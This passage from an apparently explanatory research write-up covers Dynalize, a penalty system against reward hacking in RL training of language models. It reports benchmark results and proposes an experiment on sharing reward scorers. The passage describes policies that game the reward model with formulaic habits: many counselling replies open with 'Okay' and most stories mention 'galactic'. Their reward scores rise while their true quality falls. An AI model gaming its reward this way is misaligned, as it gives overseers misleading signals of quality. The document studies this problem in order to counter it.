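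3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new answer against the current list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that applies.
4. The system drops penalties that no sampled answer triggers any more.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each of two tasks, mental health counselling and short stories. They measured quality with MindEval, which rates counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and a creative writing benchmark scored out of 100:

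| Training reward | Counselling: best | Counselling: final | Stories: best | Stories: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Late in training, the reward model gave higher scores to the policies trained without penalties, although they did worse on both benchmarks. About 60% of the counselling replies from one of these policies began with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

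Retraining the reward model didn't fix the problem. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, with the new pairs favouring answers without the penalised habits. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. The new policy's reward model score again rose while its benchmark score fell, and most of the habits Dynalize found were different from the earlier ones.

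GLM 5.2 is outside the original loop because it wasn't trained on the reward model's labels. But it also judged both benchmarks and simulated the patients in MindEval. A policy that avoids what GLM 5.2 penalizes should score well when GLM 5.2 grades it, which is the same circularity that Li and colleagues measured. The largest gain on MindEval was in the category for natural, unformulaic replies (from 2.52 to 3.66), which overlaps with what the penalties target. The other four categories improved by 0.19 to 0.35.

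Baldo and colleagues had two other language models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, judge the counselling conversations that GLM 5.2 had judged. Dynalize's advantage late in training was 0.45 points according to GLM 5.2, 0.46 according to Kimi-K3 and 0.64 according to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Preferences unique to GLM 5.2 therefore don't explain the counselling result, though a preference shared by all three models could. They did not run this check on the story results.

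The model that applies the penalties is less independent. It belongs to the same family as the policy, so it may overlook habits the two models share. If GLM 5.2 and the reward model both favor a bad habit, nobody writes a penalty for it. Psychologists could judge the final conversations, but their judgments may not settle the matter. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists had low agreement when they rated language models' answers with a shared rubric.

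### An experiment to isolate sharing

None of these checks shows whether sharing a scorer is itself good or bad. Testing that requires two scorers, A and B, and four training runs. In run AB, A labels the offline pairs and B labels the policy's pairs. In BA, the scorers swap roles, while AA and BB each use one scorer for both sets of pairs.

All four runs use the same prompts, answers, pairs, starting model and number of updates. People who don't know which run produced an answer then compare each trained policy's new answers with the starting model's. The effect of sharing is

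(AA + BB)/2 − (AB + BA)/2.

Each scorer labels each source equally often on both sides of the subtraction, so a general difference in quality between A and B cancels. Here are four invented sets of human win rates:

| Outcome | AA | AB | BA | BB | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is simply the better scorer | 60% | 57% | 57% | 54% | 0 |
| Only the scorer of the policy's answers matters | 60% | 54% | 60% | 54% | 0 |
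| A common standard helps | 60% | 54% | 54% | 58% | +5 points |
| Different scorers offset each other's errors | 54% | 58% | 58% | 54% | −4 points |

In the first case, a developer should use A for everything because A is the better scorer, not because it is shared. Anyone who ran only AA and AB would wrongly attribute the 3 points to sharing. In the second case, the developer should spend the money on a good scorer for the policy's answers and needn't worry much about relabelling the offline pairs. The third outcome would be evidence for sharing, and the fourth would favour separate scorers.

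An effect of zero would mean little if reward models A and B made the same mistakes, so they should have different base models and separate preference data. They should also be about equally accurate on both sources. With 1,000 human comparisons per policy, the margin of error on the effect of sharing is about 3 points. That margin doesn't include chance differences between training runs, so each combination needs several random seeds.

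The first version should pair answers only within each source, because scores from A and B aren't on a common scale. A second version could also pair answers across sources, after calibrating A and B with human-labelled examples. If sharing one reward model helped only when A and B were uncalibrated, its benefit would be the convenience of skipping calibration.

A and B should also score the four finished policies, which would take little extra work. If A rated AA far above BB while people saw no difference, the gap would measure how much A overrates a policy trained on its own labels.
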